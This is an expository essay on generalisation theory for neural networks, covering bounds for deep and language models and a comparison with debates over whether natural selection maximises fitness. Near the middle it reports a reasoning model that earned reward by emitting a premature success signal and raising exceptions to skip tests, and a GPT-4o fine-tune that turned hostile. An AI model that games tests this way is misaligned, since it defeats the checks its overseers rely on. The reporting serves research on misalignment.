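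Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks with more data. They suggest that this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which used larger datasets and often found typical fitting networks as good as trained ones. The gap in error rate, measured in percentage points, shrinks between 30 and 600 examples. But on MNIST the typical fitting network makes 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST this ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. The two larger architectures show the same pattern, so the MNIST results do not clearly support the view that the optimiser's role vanishes with more data.

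Madhow and Wang (2026) proved in *Deep lifts* that architecture alone can favour good solutions in ReLU networks with continuous weights. If a small network explains the data, a larger network can contain a copy of it and switch off the remaining neurons with large negative biases. The weights leaving those neurons can then take any permitted value, so the small network corresponds to a large volume of parameter settings in the larger one. Settings that do badly on new data rarely fit many examples. For instance, a setting that errs on 10 per cent of inputs fits 1,000 random examples with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. With enough data, good settings therefore take up more volume than the bad ones that also fit the data.

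The amount of data needed depends on the size of both networks and grows in proportion to the larger network's width. The theorem is therefore consistent with the failure of guessing in very wide matrix products. A second theorem allows for wrong labels, but its bound on the error rate is roughly the width times the share of wrong labels. With 100 neurons per layer and 1 per cent of the labels wrong, the bound is about 1, which guarantees nothing. Madhow and Wang describe random selection as an unrealistic learning rule and do not prove that gradient descent ends at a typical fitting network.

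## From training loss to performance on new data

Knowing which solutions training prefers does not establish the fourth claim, that the result holds on new data. Theorists study this claim by bounding the generalisation gap, the population loss minus the training loss. They call a bound vacuous if it allows results as bad as guessing.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image networks on CIFAR-10 with the real labels and again with random ones, keeping the architecture, optimiser and step sizes the same. A random label has no connection to its image, so no network can do better than chance (10 per cent) on new images. The table gives the accuracies without weight decay or data augmentation.

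| Network | Parameters | Real labels, new images | Random labels, training images | Random labels, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

With real labels, all four networks classified every training image correctly. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer. A network trained on over a million ImageNet images, with labels assigned at random from 1,000 classes, reached 95.2 per cent training accuracy.

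This rules out any useful bound based on capacity alone. Such a bound depends only on the functions a network can represent and the number of examples, so it must hold for any labels. With random labels, Inception's error rate is about 90 percentage points higher on new images than on the training images. The bound must therefore be at least about 90 points for real labels too, where the true gap is 14 points. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity, is defined by how well a class of functions can match random labels of 1 and −1 on the training inputs. It reaches its maximum of 1 for a class that matches them perfectly.

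Even fairly small networks have this capacity. Zhang and colleagues showed that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is 103,072 weights, a sixteenth as many as the small Inception has. Weight decay and data augmentation do not explain the difference either, since together they raised Inception's accuracy on new images only from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent.

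*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random-label experiment counts against the idea that training can reach only a small, simple part of what the network can represent. If training could reach only simple functions, the training error on random labels would have been high.

### Uniform convergence

If someone picks a classifier before seeing any data, its error rate on 10,000 random examples will be within 0.014 of its true error rate at least 95 per cent of the time. Training picks the classifier after seeing the examples, so this estimate no longer applies. The usual remedy is uniform convergence, a bound that holds for every function in a class at once and therefore for whichever one training picks. For k functions, n examples and a failure probability δ, the measured and true error rates differ by at most

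√(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.030 for a million functions. For 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ functions, one for each way of assigning one of two labels to every example, it is 0.59, which is higher than the 0.5 error rate of random guessing.

After the random-label experiments, researchers tried to restrict the class to networks that training reaches, such as those whose weights stay near their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, proved that this approach can fail even if the class contains only functions that gradient descent outputs and all of them have a tiny error rate on new data.

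Their example has n training examples, each with a label y of 1 or −1. Each input has two parts. The first is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, so it reveals the label. The second is noise, D independent Gaussian values with variance 32/D. A linear model starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step per training example, with step size 1, to increase y times its output. Its weights on the first part are then 2nu, and its weights on the second part are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

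Suppose D = 1,024n. The model classifies an example correctly if y times its output is positive. The values are:

- On a new example, the first part contributes 4 and the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 1. The model errs about 0.003 per cent of the time.
- On a training example, the noise also contributes its own squared length, about 32, for a total of about 36.
- On a training example with the sign of its noise reversed, the total is about 4 − 32 = −28, so the model is wrong.

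Reversing the noise in the whole training set S gives a dataset S′ on which the model gets every example wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ is as likely a sample as S. A uniform bound may fail on a fraction δ of all datasets, but it must hold for every function on the rest. With δ at most ¼, the chance that S or S′ is among the exceptions is at most ½. Otherwise, the bound must hold for the function trained on S when it is evaluated on S′. Its measured error rate on S′ is 100 per cent and its true error rate is about 0.003 per cent, so the bound on the gap between them must be at least 0.9999.

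Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate points on two spheres with radii 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all the moved points, although its error rate on random new points was low and fell as the training set grew.

On real data, too, published bounds rose as the test error fell. In five-layer networks trained on MNIST with one example per batch, the test error fell roughly like n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples, while two well-known bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the error would fall by a factor of about 3.3 and the bounds would rise by a factor of at least about 6.6. The mismatch was smaller with larger batches.

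Nagarajan and Kolter point out that their argument does not apply to a bound that only limits how far the true error can exceed the measured error. The argument relies on the measured error being far too high on S′, whereas overfitting makes it too low. Existing techniques, however, bound the difference in both directions. The theorem also leaves open whether uniform convergence works when training includes weight decay.

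### Replies to the counterexample

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) applies uniform convergence to a surrogate, a second predictor that resembles the trained one but belongs to a simpler class. The paper splits the generalisation gap into three parts: the difference in population loss between the two predictors, the surrogate's own gap, and the difference in training loss. In the example above, the surrogate could be the same model with its noise weights set to zero. It has only a few weights, so uniform convergence can bound its gap, and a direct calculation shows that restoring the noise weights adds 0.003 per cent to the error rate.

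Negrea and colleagues use the method on linear regression with more features than examples, where the minimum-norm solution fits noisy answers exactly. Their surrogate is the minimum-norm solution for the same inputs with noise-free answers. Uniform convergence keeps part of its role in this method, but the difference in population loss between the two solutions needs a separate argument for each problem.

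Another reply, *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020), requires the bound to cover only functions with zero error on the sample at hand. The function trained on S has 100 per cent error on S′, so the bound need not cover that function on S′. The paper proves that this kind of bound works for low-norm solutions in one linear regression problem where ordinary norm-based bounds fail, and *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extends the approach to a wider range of linear regression problems. Neither result covers a trained deep network. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that the replies require either a surrogate predictor or a restricted problem.

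### Stability of the training procedure

We can also bound the gap by studying the training procedure instead of a class of functions. Suppose we train one network on a dataset and another on the same dataset with example i replaced by a fresh one. The old example i is new data for the second network, so its expected loss on that example equals the population loss. If replacing a single example never changes the expected loss on any example by more than ε, the procedure is uniformly stable, and the expected generalisation gap is at most ε.

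In *Train faster, generalize better*, Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer bound ε for SGD by running it on both datasets with the same random order of examples.

1. At each step, SGD picks an example that the datasets share with probability 1 − 1/n. If the loss is convex and the step size is at most 2/β, this step cannot move the two runs further apart.
2. With probability 1/n, SGD picks the example that differs. If no gradient is longer than G, this step adds at most 2ηG to the distance.
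3. The expected distance at the end is therefore at most 2G/n times the sum of the step sizes.
4. The loss changes by at most G per unit of distance, so ε is at most 2G²/n times that sum.

With n = 50,000, G = 1 and η = 0.01, each pass through the data adds 0.02 to the bound, so ten passes give 0.2. Adding a penalty (μ/2)‖w‖² stops this growth, because every step then pulls the two runs together. With small enough steps, the bound becomes 2G²/(μn) for any number of passes, where G now includes the penalty's gradient. If μ = 0.01 and G is still 1, the bound is 0.004.

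For non-convex losses, an ordinary step can multiply the distance between the runs by up to 1 + ηβ. The proof relies on SGD usually taking many steps before it first uses the example that differs, and on step sizes of at most c/t at step t, which are small by then. With β = 100, c = 0.01 and ten passes, the bound is about 0.004, but the step sizes add up to only 0.137, so the parameters can barely move from their starting point. With c = 1, the bound is about 9, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

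Zhang and colleagues add that uniform stability is a worst case over all datasets, so it has the same value for real and random labels. A procedure that fits random labels has a gap of about 0.9 on them, and therefore cannot be uniformly stable with a small ε. The theorem still holds, but its bound cannot be small for runs long enough to memorise random labels.

A bound that depends on the training procedure is not guaranteed to be tight. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that, for models with more parameters than examples, no bound computed only from the training set and the learned function is close to the population loss for every algorithm and distribution. Even when the bound can also depend on the algorithm, an algorithm that does well on certain distributions has no bound that is tight on all of them.

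### A PAC-Bayes bound, with numbers

A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") can depend on the weights that training found. One first fixes a probability distribution P over the weights, without looking at the training data. After training, one chooses another distribution Q, usually concentrated near the trained weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, every choice of Q satisfies

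population error ≤ training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ))/(2(n − 1))).

Both errors are averages over networks with weights drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), and grows as Q moves away from P or becomes much narrower. With n = 60,000, a divergence of 5,000 nats and δ = 0.05:

- ln(n/δ) = ln(1,200,000) ≈ 14
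- (5,000 + 14)/(2 × 59,999) ≈ 0.0418
- √0.0418 ≈ 0.20

So the gap is at most about 0.20. This form of the bound is loose when the training error is small. If the networks drawn from Q make no training errors, the original theorem limits the population error to about 0.08.

The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, because a weight adds to the divergence only to the extent that Q differs from P in that weight. Suppose P gives every weight a Gaussian distribution. If Q keeps a weight's mean but narrows its standard deviation to a hundredth of that under P, the weight adds about 4.1 nats. If Q instead keeps the standard deviation and shifts the mean by a tenth of it, the weight adds 0.005 nats. Narrowing 471,000 weights to a hundredth would add 1.9 million nats, far too many for 60,000 examples.

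In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained what they believed to be the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more parameters than examples. They used SGD to train a network with 471,000 parameters on 55,000 MNIST images to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They then centred P on the random starting weights and adjusted Q by gradient descent on the bound. The divergence between Q and P was 5,144 nats, about 0.011 per parameter, and the bound on the error rate was 16.1 per cent.

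That bound applies to a randomised network that draws new weights from Q for every image. Its test error was about 3.4 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for the original network. With random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 nats and the bound was vacuous. Unlike a capacity bound, a PAC-Bayes bound can therefore distinguish learning from memorising. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues more generally that decades-old frameworks can explain the random-label results, because a model may be very flexible and still favour simple solutions.

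Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds derived in the usual way are also nearly vacuous for the trained models in their examples. They conjecture that real networks combine a simple decision boundary with many tiny fluctuations specific to the training data. Randomising or compressing a network may remove these fluctuations, which would explain why the non-vacuous bounds apply to modified networks.

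### Bounds for language models

A related bound replaces the divergence KL(Q‖P) with b·ln 2, apart from small terms, where b is the size of the compressed model in bits. It requires no randomisation, but it applies to the decompressed model.

Generalization bounds are harder to prove for language models because the tokens in a text depend on one another and the loss on a token, the negative logarithm of its predicted probability, has no upper limit. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treated whole documents as the independent examples and limited the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. They kept the model files small enough by training in a restricted form with few free values, and obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with over 800 million parameters.

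In a variant that samples fixed-length sequences from the training corpus, the bound was 12.09 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. The bound on the share of wrong next-token predictions was 96.17 per cent. "The" makes up roughly one word in twenty of English text, so a program that always predicted it would do about as well as this bound guarantees. The bounds prove only that the model learned a little that applies beyond its training data.

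Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, derived bounds that treat individual tokens as data points. Because tokens are far more numerous than documents, these bounds require much less compression, and they are non-vacuous even for LLaMA2-70B, a model that people use in practice. But they hold the contexts in the training text fixed and average only over which token could have come next in each, so they do not bound the loss on new documents.

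Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened this token-level bound for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. They give a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000 and weights stored in 3 bits each. The file then has about 0.1 nats per training token, and the gap is at most about 1.8 nats per token:

- 1.2 for the size of the file, multiplied by the loss from guessing
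- 0.5 for mixing in the uniform distribution
- 0.1 for the loss of precision in the weights
- 0.03 for the variation of the loss between tokens

The training loss is around 2 nats, so the certified loss is about 3.8, compared with 10.8 for random guessing. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to choosing evenly among 7 tokens, and 3.8 to choosing among 45. The bound covers a model with 3-bit weights whose predictions are mixed with the uniform distribution, so the model would pick a token completely at random about one time in ten.

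The bound tightens with scale when data grow in proportion to parameters, because the loss varies less between tokens and rounding the weights does less harm. Better compression also tightens the bound. *Requential Coding* (2026) adapts it to a coding method that uses self-generated training data, and reports a certified gap of 0.26 nats per token for a model with 247 million parameters.

Two other recent papers measure complexity differently. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts active features in a sparse dictionary instead of parameters. For GPT-2 Small, the measured loss was 7.37 bits and the certified loss was 14.84 bits, just below the 15.62 bits for guessing. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the bound was vacuous. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) derives a complexity measure from the losses recorded during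 training. The measure's correlation with the generalization gap is above 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the bound applies only to a fixed, finite test set.

### One pass over fresh data

All these bounds account for how the trained weights depend on the examples used to compute the training loss. A single pass over independent examples avoids this problem. The current weights depend only on earlier batches, so each new batch's gradient equals the population gradient on average.

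This stops being true when examples repeat. Suppose a model predicts the same number w for every example, the targets have a population mean of 0, and the training set contains only the targets 1 and 3. With squared error, repeated passes with small steps bring w close to 2. At w = 2, the gradients on the two training examples average to zero, but the slope of the population loss is 4. Further passes over the same examples would keep w near 2, while a step on a fresh example would, on average, move it towards 0.

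If every batch is fresh, the convergence theorems for SGD apply directly to the population loss, under the same conditions as before. The fourth claim then becomes part of the second and third. Each step uses a new batch, so the amount of data limits the number of steps. The 184 billion steps in the earlier example with noisy gradients would require 184 billion fresh batches. A single pass over a finite dataset may therefore end far from any stationary point of the population loss.

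A single pass also gives a simple performance guarantee. The loss on each batch, measured just before the update, is a fair test of the current weights. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with 95 per cent probability the average of these measurements over 10,000 batches is at most 0.012 below the average population loss of the networks along the run, whatever the size of the network. The guarantee covers this average rather than the last network specifically, although for convex losses a network with the averaged weights does at least as well.

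Finzi and colleagues describe language-model pre-training as mostly a single pass over the data, and report that the gap between training loss and loss on new data tends to be extremely small in that setting. Real training examples are not fully independent, because the text contains duplicates and related documents. Later stages of training may also reuse examples.

### A change of distribution

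All these guarantees assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data. If they come from a different one, the network can fail on them even when a tight bound holds.

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. They trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When they placed the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles on the way. Heading for the coin and heading for the end earn the same reward on every training level, so more levels of that kind could not have separated the two. (Whether a trained network itself pursues an objective is a question for the next section.)

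In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave no such answers. A bound on the fine-tuning loss would have covered new programming requests of the same kind, but not those questions.

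### An objective that differs from the intention

Even without any change of distribution, training can produce behaviour the designers didn't want if the reward measures something other than what they intended. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described training a reasoning model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, using automatic tests to decide the reward. The model learned to end the program with a success signal before all the tests had run, and to raise an exception that made the system skip tests. Both tricks earned the reward without a working solution, and they worked on so many tasks that they became widespread during training.

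Generalisation theory has begun to cover this kind of training, as in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). But a bound on the expected reward applies to whatever the checker rewards. In Baker and colleagues' training environment, the tricks would also have earned the reward on new tasks with the same flaws, so a correct bound could have guaranteed a high score for a model that had not solved the tasks.

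## Whether natural selection maximises fitness

People often reason about training by comparing it to natural selection, which also produces things that work well through many small changes. But biologists disagree about whether selection maximises anything. Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* reports that behavioural ecologists routinely assume selection maximises fitness, which is roughly the number of offspring an organism leaves. Most population geneticists, who study how gene frequencies change, doubt that anyone can justify this assumption.

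### Four meanings of "maximises fitness"

Birch distinguishes claims about a population's mean fitness from claims about each organism's fitness. He also distinguishes claims about where a population settles from claims about the direction in which it changes.

| | Where the population settles | Which way it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | A population is at a stable equilibrium exactly when its mean fitness is at a maximum | Away from equilibrium, selection reliably pushes mean fitness up |
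| Individual fitness | A population is at a stable equilibrium exactly when every organism has the fittest feasible traits | Away from equilibrium, selection reliably pushes the population towards that state |

The claim about the movement of mean fitness corresponds to the second of the four claims about training, that the steps improve the objective. The claim about its equilibrium corresponds to the third, that the process ends at an optimum. In 1932 Sewall Wright pictured a population climbing an "adaptive landscape" whose height is mean fitness, so he also assumed the first claim, that there is an objective. The claims about individuals have no direct counterpart, because training changes one network rather than a population. No claim in the table corresponds to the fourth, about new data, because they all concern the environment in which selection is acting.

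### One gene with constant fitnesses

Wright's picture is accurate for a single gene under simple conditions. People carry two copies of the gene involved in sickle-cell disease, and each copy can be the normal version (allele) or the sickle one. Suppose people with two normal copies have a fitness of 0.9, because malaria kills some of them. People with one copy of each have some protection from malaria and a fitness of 1, and people with two sickle copies have severe anaemia and a fitness of 0.2. If q is the frequency of the sickle allele and people mate at random, the mean fitness is

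m = 1 − 0.1(1 − q)² − 0.8q².

By a formula of Wright's, selection changes q in one generation by

Δq = [q(1 − q)/(2m)] × dm/dq.

This is gradient ascent on mean fitness with a step size that depends on q. At q = 0.05 the slope is 0.11, and q rises by about 0.003. The population settles at q = 1/9, where mean fitness reaches its maximum of 0.911.

Nevertheless, only 20 per cent of people at this equilibrium have the best genotype, one normal copy and one sickle copy, while 79 per cent have two normal copies and 1 per cent have two sickle copies. If everyone had one of each, mean fitness would be 1, but it would drop to 0.775 in one generation because a quarter of the children would have two normal copies and a quarter two sickle copies. Selection would not contribute to that drop, since all the parents would be equally fit.

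According to Birch, mean fitness reliably increases in models with one gene, random mating, constant fitnesses and differences in survival only, and it is at a maximum at every stable equilibrium. If any one of these assumptions fails, neither result is guaranteed. Even when they all hold, the maximum may be local. For example, if people with one copy of each allele were the least fit, mean fitness would have two peaks, and the population could end up at the lower one.

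### When selection lowers mean fitness

In 1964 Patrick Moran built a model with two genes in which mean fitness falls and the population settles far from any fitness peak. Birch reports that Moran thought this discredited the idea of an adaptive landscape.

Mean fitness can fall even in a simpler model than Moran's. Each organism carries one copy of each of two genes, one with versions A and a, the other with versions B and b. The combination AB has a fitness of 1.1, ab has 1, and the mixed combinations Ab and aB have 0.5. The population starts with 10 per cent AB and 90 per cent ab, giving a mean fitness of 1.01. Since AB organisms leave more offspring, A and B both rise in frequency to 10.9 per cent. But mating breaks up the AB combination, because half the offspring of an AB and an ab parent are mixed. The next generation is 6.0 per cent AB, 84.3 per cent ab and 9.7 per cent mixed, with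 a mean fitness of 0.958. Eventually A and B die out, leaving a mean fitness of 1, which is lower than the initial 1.01.

Mean fitness can also fall without mixing of genes if an organism's fitness depends on what others do. Suppose organisms meet in random pairs and either cooperate or defect, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each, and two defectors have 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 and the cooperator has none. Offspring behave like their parent.

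If a fraction x of the population cooperates, a cooperator has 3x offspring on average and a defector has 1 + 4x. Defectors always have 1 + x more offspring, so they spread. As they spread, x falls, and so does the mean fitness, 1 + 3x − x². If defectors start at 1 per cent of the population, cooperators are below 1 per cent after 13 generations, and the mean fitness has fallen every generation, from nearly 3 to about 1.

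At the end, every organism is doing the best it can given what the others do, because a lone cooperator would leave no offspring. This is a Nash equilibrium. Individual fitness is at a maximum in this limited sense, even though mean fitness is at its lowest. In the sickle-cell example, mean fitness is at its maximum, but most individuals are less fit than the fittest ones.

Biologists call this frequency dependence, and it is common. Sarkar concludes in *Formal Darwinism* (2014) that selection under frequency dependence typically does not maximise mean fitness, and finds it implausible that such selection maximises anything closely related to fitness. Birch adds that a population can evolve towards a point where fitness is at a minimum. Organisms that differ slightly from the majority in either direction then do better than the majority, and the population may split in two.

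Under some forms of frequency dependence, selection has no objective. If three types beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, each spreads in turn by outcompeting the one before. When the population returns to its earlier make-up, any function of that make-up returns to its earlier value, so no such function can rise throughout the cycle. Barry Sinervo and Curt Lively described such a cycle in lizards in 1996.

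### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In 1930 Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics, stated a "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which says that a population's fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness. Because a variance is never negative, most population geneticists for decades took the theorem to mean that mean fitness never falls, and so considered it false. But Fisher rejected Sewall Wright's use of the theorem, and in 1941 he published his own example in which mean fitness falls. Even if mean fitness never fell, a population might not reach a maximum, just as a training loss can keep falling without approaching a minimum.

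George Price proposed in 1972 that the theorem concerns only part of the change in mean fitness, and on this reading it is exactly true. To define that part, we give each allele a number, called its average effect, and let g be the sum of these numbers over an organism's alleles. We choose the numbers to minimise the mean squared difference between g and the organism's fitness f, as in linear regression.

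1. The regression errors, f − g, average zero, so the mean of g equals the mean fitness m.
2. Hold the average effects fixed. An organism with fitness f contributes f/m times as many gene copies as the average one, so the mean of g changes by Cov(g, f)/m. (This is a case of the Price equation, which the next section explains.) Mating rearranges alleles without changing their frequencies, so it does not affect this result.
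3. Regression errors are uncorrelated with the fitted values, so Cov(g, f) = Var(g).
4. The change in mean fitness with average effects held fixed is therefore Var(g)/m.

Var(g) is the additive genetic variance. The division by m appears because this version counts in generations, while Fisher's used continuous time.

If the alleles' effects add up and stay constant, this partial change equals the total change. *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Grafen, 2018) takes such an example from Warren Ewens and Sabin Lessard. Three genotypes have fitnesses of 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 and make up 20, 40 and 40 per cent of the population. The mean is 0.98 and the variance 0.0056, so the theorem gives an increase of 0.0057, and under random mating the mean does rise to 0.9857. The table compares this with one generation of the earlier examples.

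| Example | Fisher's partial change | Everything else | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects that add up | +0.0057 | 0 | +0.0057 |
| Everyone has one sickle copy | 0 | −0.225 | −0.225 |
| Two genes, 10% AB | +0.0009 | −0.0534 | −0.0525 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 90% cooperators | +0.112 | −0.187 | −0.075 |

The theorem holds in every row, but the sign of the partial change does not reveal whether the next generation will be fitter.

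### Whether the partial change measures selection

Grafen defends the theorem as the mathematical form of Darwin's argument that selection is an improving process. On this view, the partial change is the effect of natural selection, and the rest of the total change has other causes. Grafen divides the rest into two parts. One comes from the way alleles combine in organisms, and it can be non-zero even when all organisms are equally fit, as in the second row of the table. It would also affect average height if the alleles did not affect height additively, so it cannot be an effect of selection. The other part comes from changes in the fitness of each genotype between this generation and the next. Grafen excludes these changes because they happen after selection has acted, and selection works without foresight.

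Birch replies that selection often causes the changes that Grafen leaves out. In the prisoner's dilemma, selection causes defectors to spread, which lowers everyone's fitness. Ewens, who brought Price's reading to wide attention in 1989, also denies that the partial change is the part due to selection. He suggests it is the part one can calculate without knowing who mates with whom.

In 2008, Samir Okasha proposed as a compromise that the partial change is the change selection would cause in a constant environment. The environment then has to include the frequencies of all the genes in the population. Birch objects that selection works by changing those frequencies, so where fitness depends on them, selection can never act in a constant environment of this kind.

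Grafen has a good case about the second row, where no selection occurs. The dispute about the last row is partly over what "due to selection" means, and neither answer changes the numbers. But a guarantee that the steps improve mean fitness has to cover the total change, and Fisher's theorem does not give such a guarantee.

### Formal Darwinism

Grafen's larger project, Formal Darwinism, is about individuals rather than averages. Grafen writes in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* that the project aims to derive from population genetics the ecologists' treatment of an organism as an agent that maximises something.

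*The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* (Grafen, 2008) starts with a set of possible traits and a function that gives the number of offspring for each. An organism is optimal if no trait in the set would give it more offspring. Grafen then defines two conditions on a population. There is "no scope for selection" if no conceivable gene would change in frequency, whichever organisms carried it. There is "no potential for selection" if no alternative trait in the set would spread after one organism adopted it.

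Every organism is optimal exactly when no conceivable gene would change in frequency and no alternative trait would spread. If all organisms are optimal, they have equal numbers of offspring, so no gene is associated with having more, and no alternative trait does better. Conversely, if no conceivable gene would change in frequency, all organisms must have equal numbers of offspring, and if no alternative trait would spread, that number must be the highest available. The proof assumes fair inheritance and leaves out mutation.

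Grafen concedes that this simplest result is fairly obvious but considers its extensions more significant. For example, under uncertainty, the quantity to maximise is the expected number of offspring relative to the population's mean. One extra offspring in a bad year, when the mean is 1, therefore counts four times as much as one in a good year, when the mean is 4.

Birch's main objection is that Grafen's two conditions do not describe a stable equilibrium. The sickle-cell population at q = 1/9 is stable, but there is scope for selection, because a gene that gave resistance to malaria without anaemia would spread. A population where everyone has one sickle copy meets both conditions, since all its members are equally fit and already have the best trait, but the next generation will not all have one copy. So the theorem does not show that organisms in a stable population are optimal. It also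 does not show that selection moves a population towards optimality, because it also holds when types replace each other in a cycle.

Okasha and Paternotte (2014) argue in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links* that Grafen's results cannot justify the ecologists' assumption that genetics rarely keeps the best trait from taking over, because the results would be true even if it almost always did. The success of research based on the assumption would be better evidence for it. Okasha and Paternotte do see a use for the results as axioms that any definition of fitness should satisfy.

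Grafen argues that the examples of falling mean fitness are irrelevant. An ecologist who calls an eye optimal is comparing it with other eyes the animal could have, and makes no claim about a population's gene frequencies. This is a fair reply to Moran's model and the prisoner's dilemma, but it does not answer the sickle-cell objection, which concerns individuals. In a response to critics, *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014), Grafen admitted some overselling but rejected every charge of substantive technical error.

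Social behaviour complicates the project further, because an organism's genes can also spread through its relatives. Grafen's version for social interactions replaces number of offspring with inclusive fitness, which weights an organism's effects on its relatives by how closely related they are. *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization* (Lehmann and Rousset, 2014) points out that this version requires the effects of different organisms' behaviour to add together, which is unusual in social life.

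In their example, each organism sacrifices itself with probability z, and the survivors benefit from the sacrifices of their neighbours. An organism's expected number of offspring is proportional to (1 − z)(1 + azₙ), where zₙ is the neighbours' probability of sacrifice and a measures the benefit. If R is the relatedness between neighbours, selection drives z to the maximum of

log(1 − z) + R·log(1 + az),

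after correcting a sign in the published formula. With a = 4 and R = ½, this maximum is at z = 1/6, where the average number of offspring is 1.39 times the baseline. The average would be highest at z = 3/8, where it is 1.56 times the baseline. Selection therefore has an objective here and reaches its optimum, but Lehmann and Rousset find no clear biological meaning in the objective.

### The streetcar defence

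Peter Hammerstein offered a different defence of individual maximisation in 1996. He compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops, which depend on genetic detail, before its final one. The sickle-cell equilibrium would be a temporary stop. If a mutation made every carrier resistant to malaria without causing anaemia, its carriers would have a fitness of 1 in a population with a mean of 0.911, so the mutation would at first spread by nearly 10 per cent per generation. This defence does not work for formal Darwinism, because formal Darwinism excludes mutation.

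Theory alone cannot establish whether a population will reach the final stop. A suitable mutation has to occur, and, as Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman stressed, the conditions of selection have to stay the same in the meantime. The final stop is also only a Nash equilibrium, and in the prisoner's dilemma everyone defects at equilibrium. Okasha and Paternotte add that a population does not always reach such a stable state when organisms' fitnesses depend on one another.

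Birch suggests giving up the search for a universal principle and asking under what conditions selection does maximise fitness, and whether those conditions held for a particular trait. Theorists of training do something similar when they prove that gradient descent reaches the lowest loss for very wide networks or under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality.

### What a fixed loss gives SGD

SGD on a fixed loss avoids the causes of falling mean fitness in these examples. Each step starts from exactly the parameters that the last step produced, with no equivalent to the reshuffling of genes by mating. The loss at a given setting of the parameters does not depend on earlier training or on what other networks exist, so a step cannot change the loss function.

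A step of SGD can still raise the loss, but a smaller step or a larger batch usually prevents this. Weaker selection sometimes keeps mean fitness from falling in a similar way. In 1965 Motoo Kimura showed that when selection and the interactions between genes are weak, mean fitness soon rises at roughly the rate in Fisher's theorem. But weaker selection does not help in the prisoner's dilemma. If the payoffs had a tenth of their effect on the number of offspring, defectors would spread more slowly, but mean fitness would still fall in every generation.

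Training loses this advantage when networks learn by playing against each other. Suppose a network plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself and cooperates with probability x, while the copy cooperates with probability y. The network's expected payoff is 1 + 4y − x − xy. If the training program treats y as fixed, the slope in x is −(1 + y), so training leads to defection and a payoff of 1, as selection does. If the program accounts for x and y being equal, the payoff is 1 + 3x − x², whose slope of 3 − 2x is always positive, so training leads to cooperation and a payoff of 3. Both methods differentiate the same payoff correctly, but only the second follows the gradient of the players' average payoff.

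### What the products of selection and training pursue

Whether a process maximises something is a separate question from whether its products do. Paternotte (2020) makes this distinction for evolution in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy* and argues that neither kind of maximisation implies the other. The sickle-cell and prisoner's dilemma examples also show this.

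An organism can behave as if it were maximising fitness without trying to. Biologists describe plants this way, and plants do not try to do anything. People do make plans, but mostly to get things such as food, comfort and company, which tended to go along with having surviving children, and many people use contraception to avoid having children.

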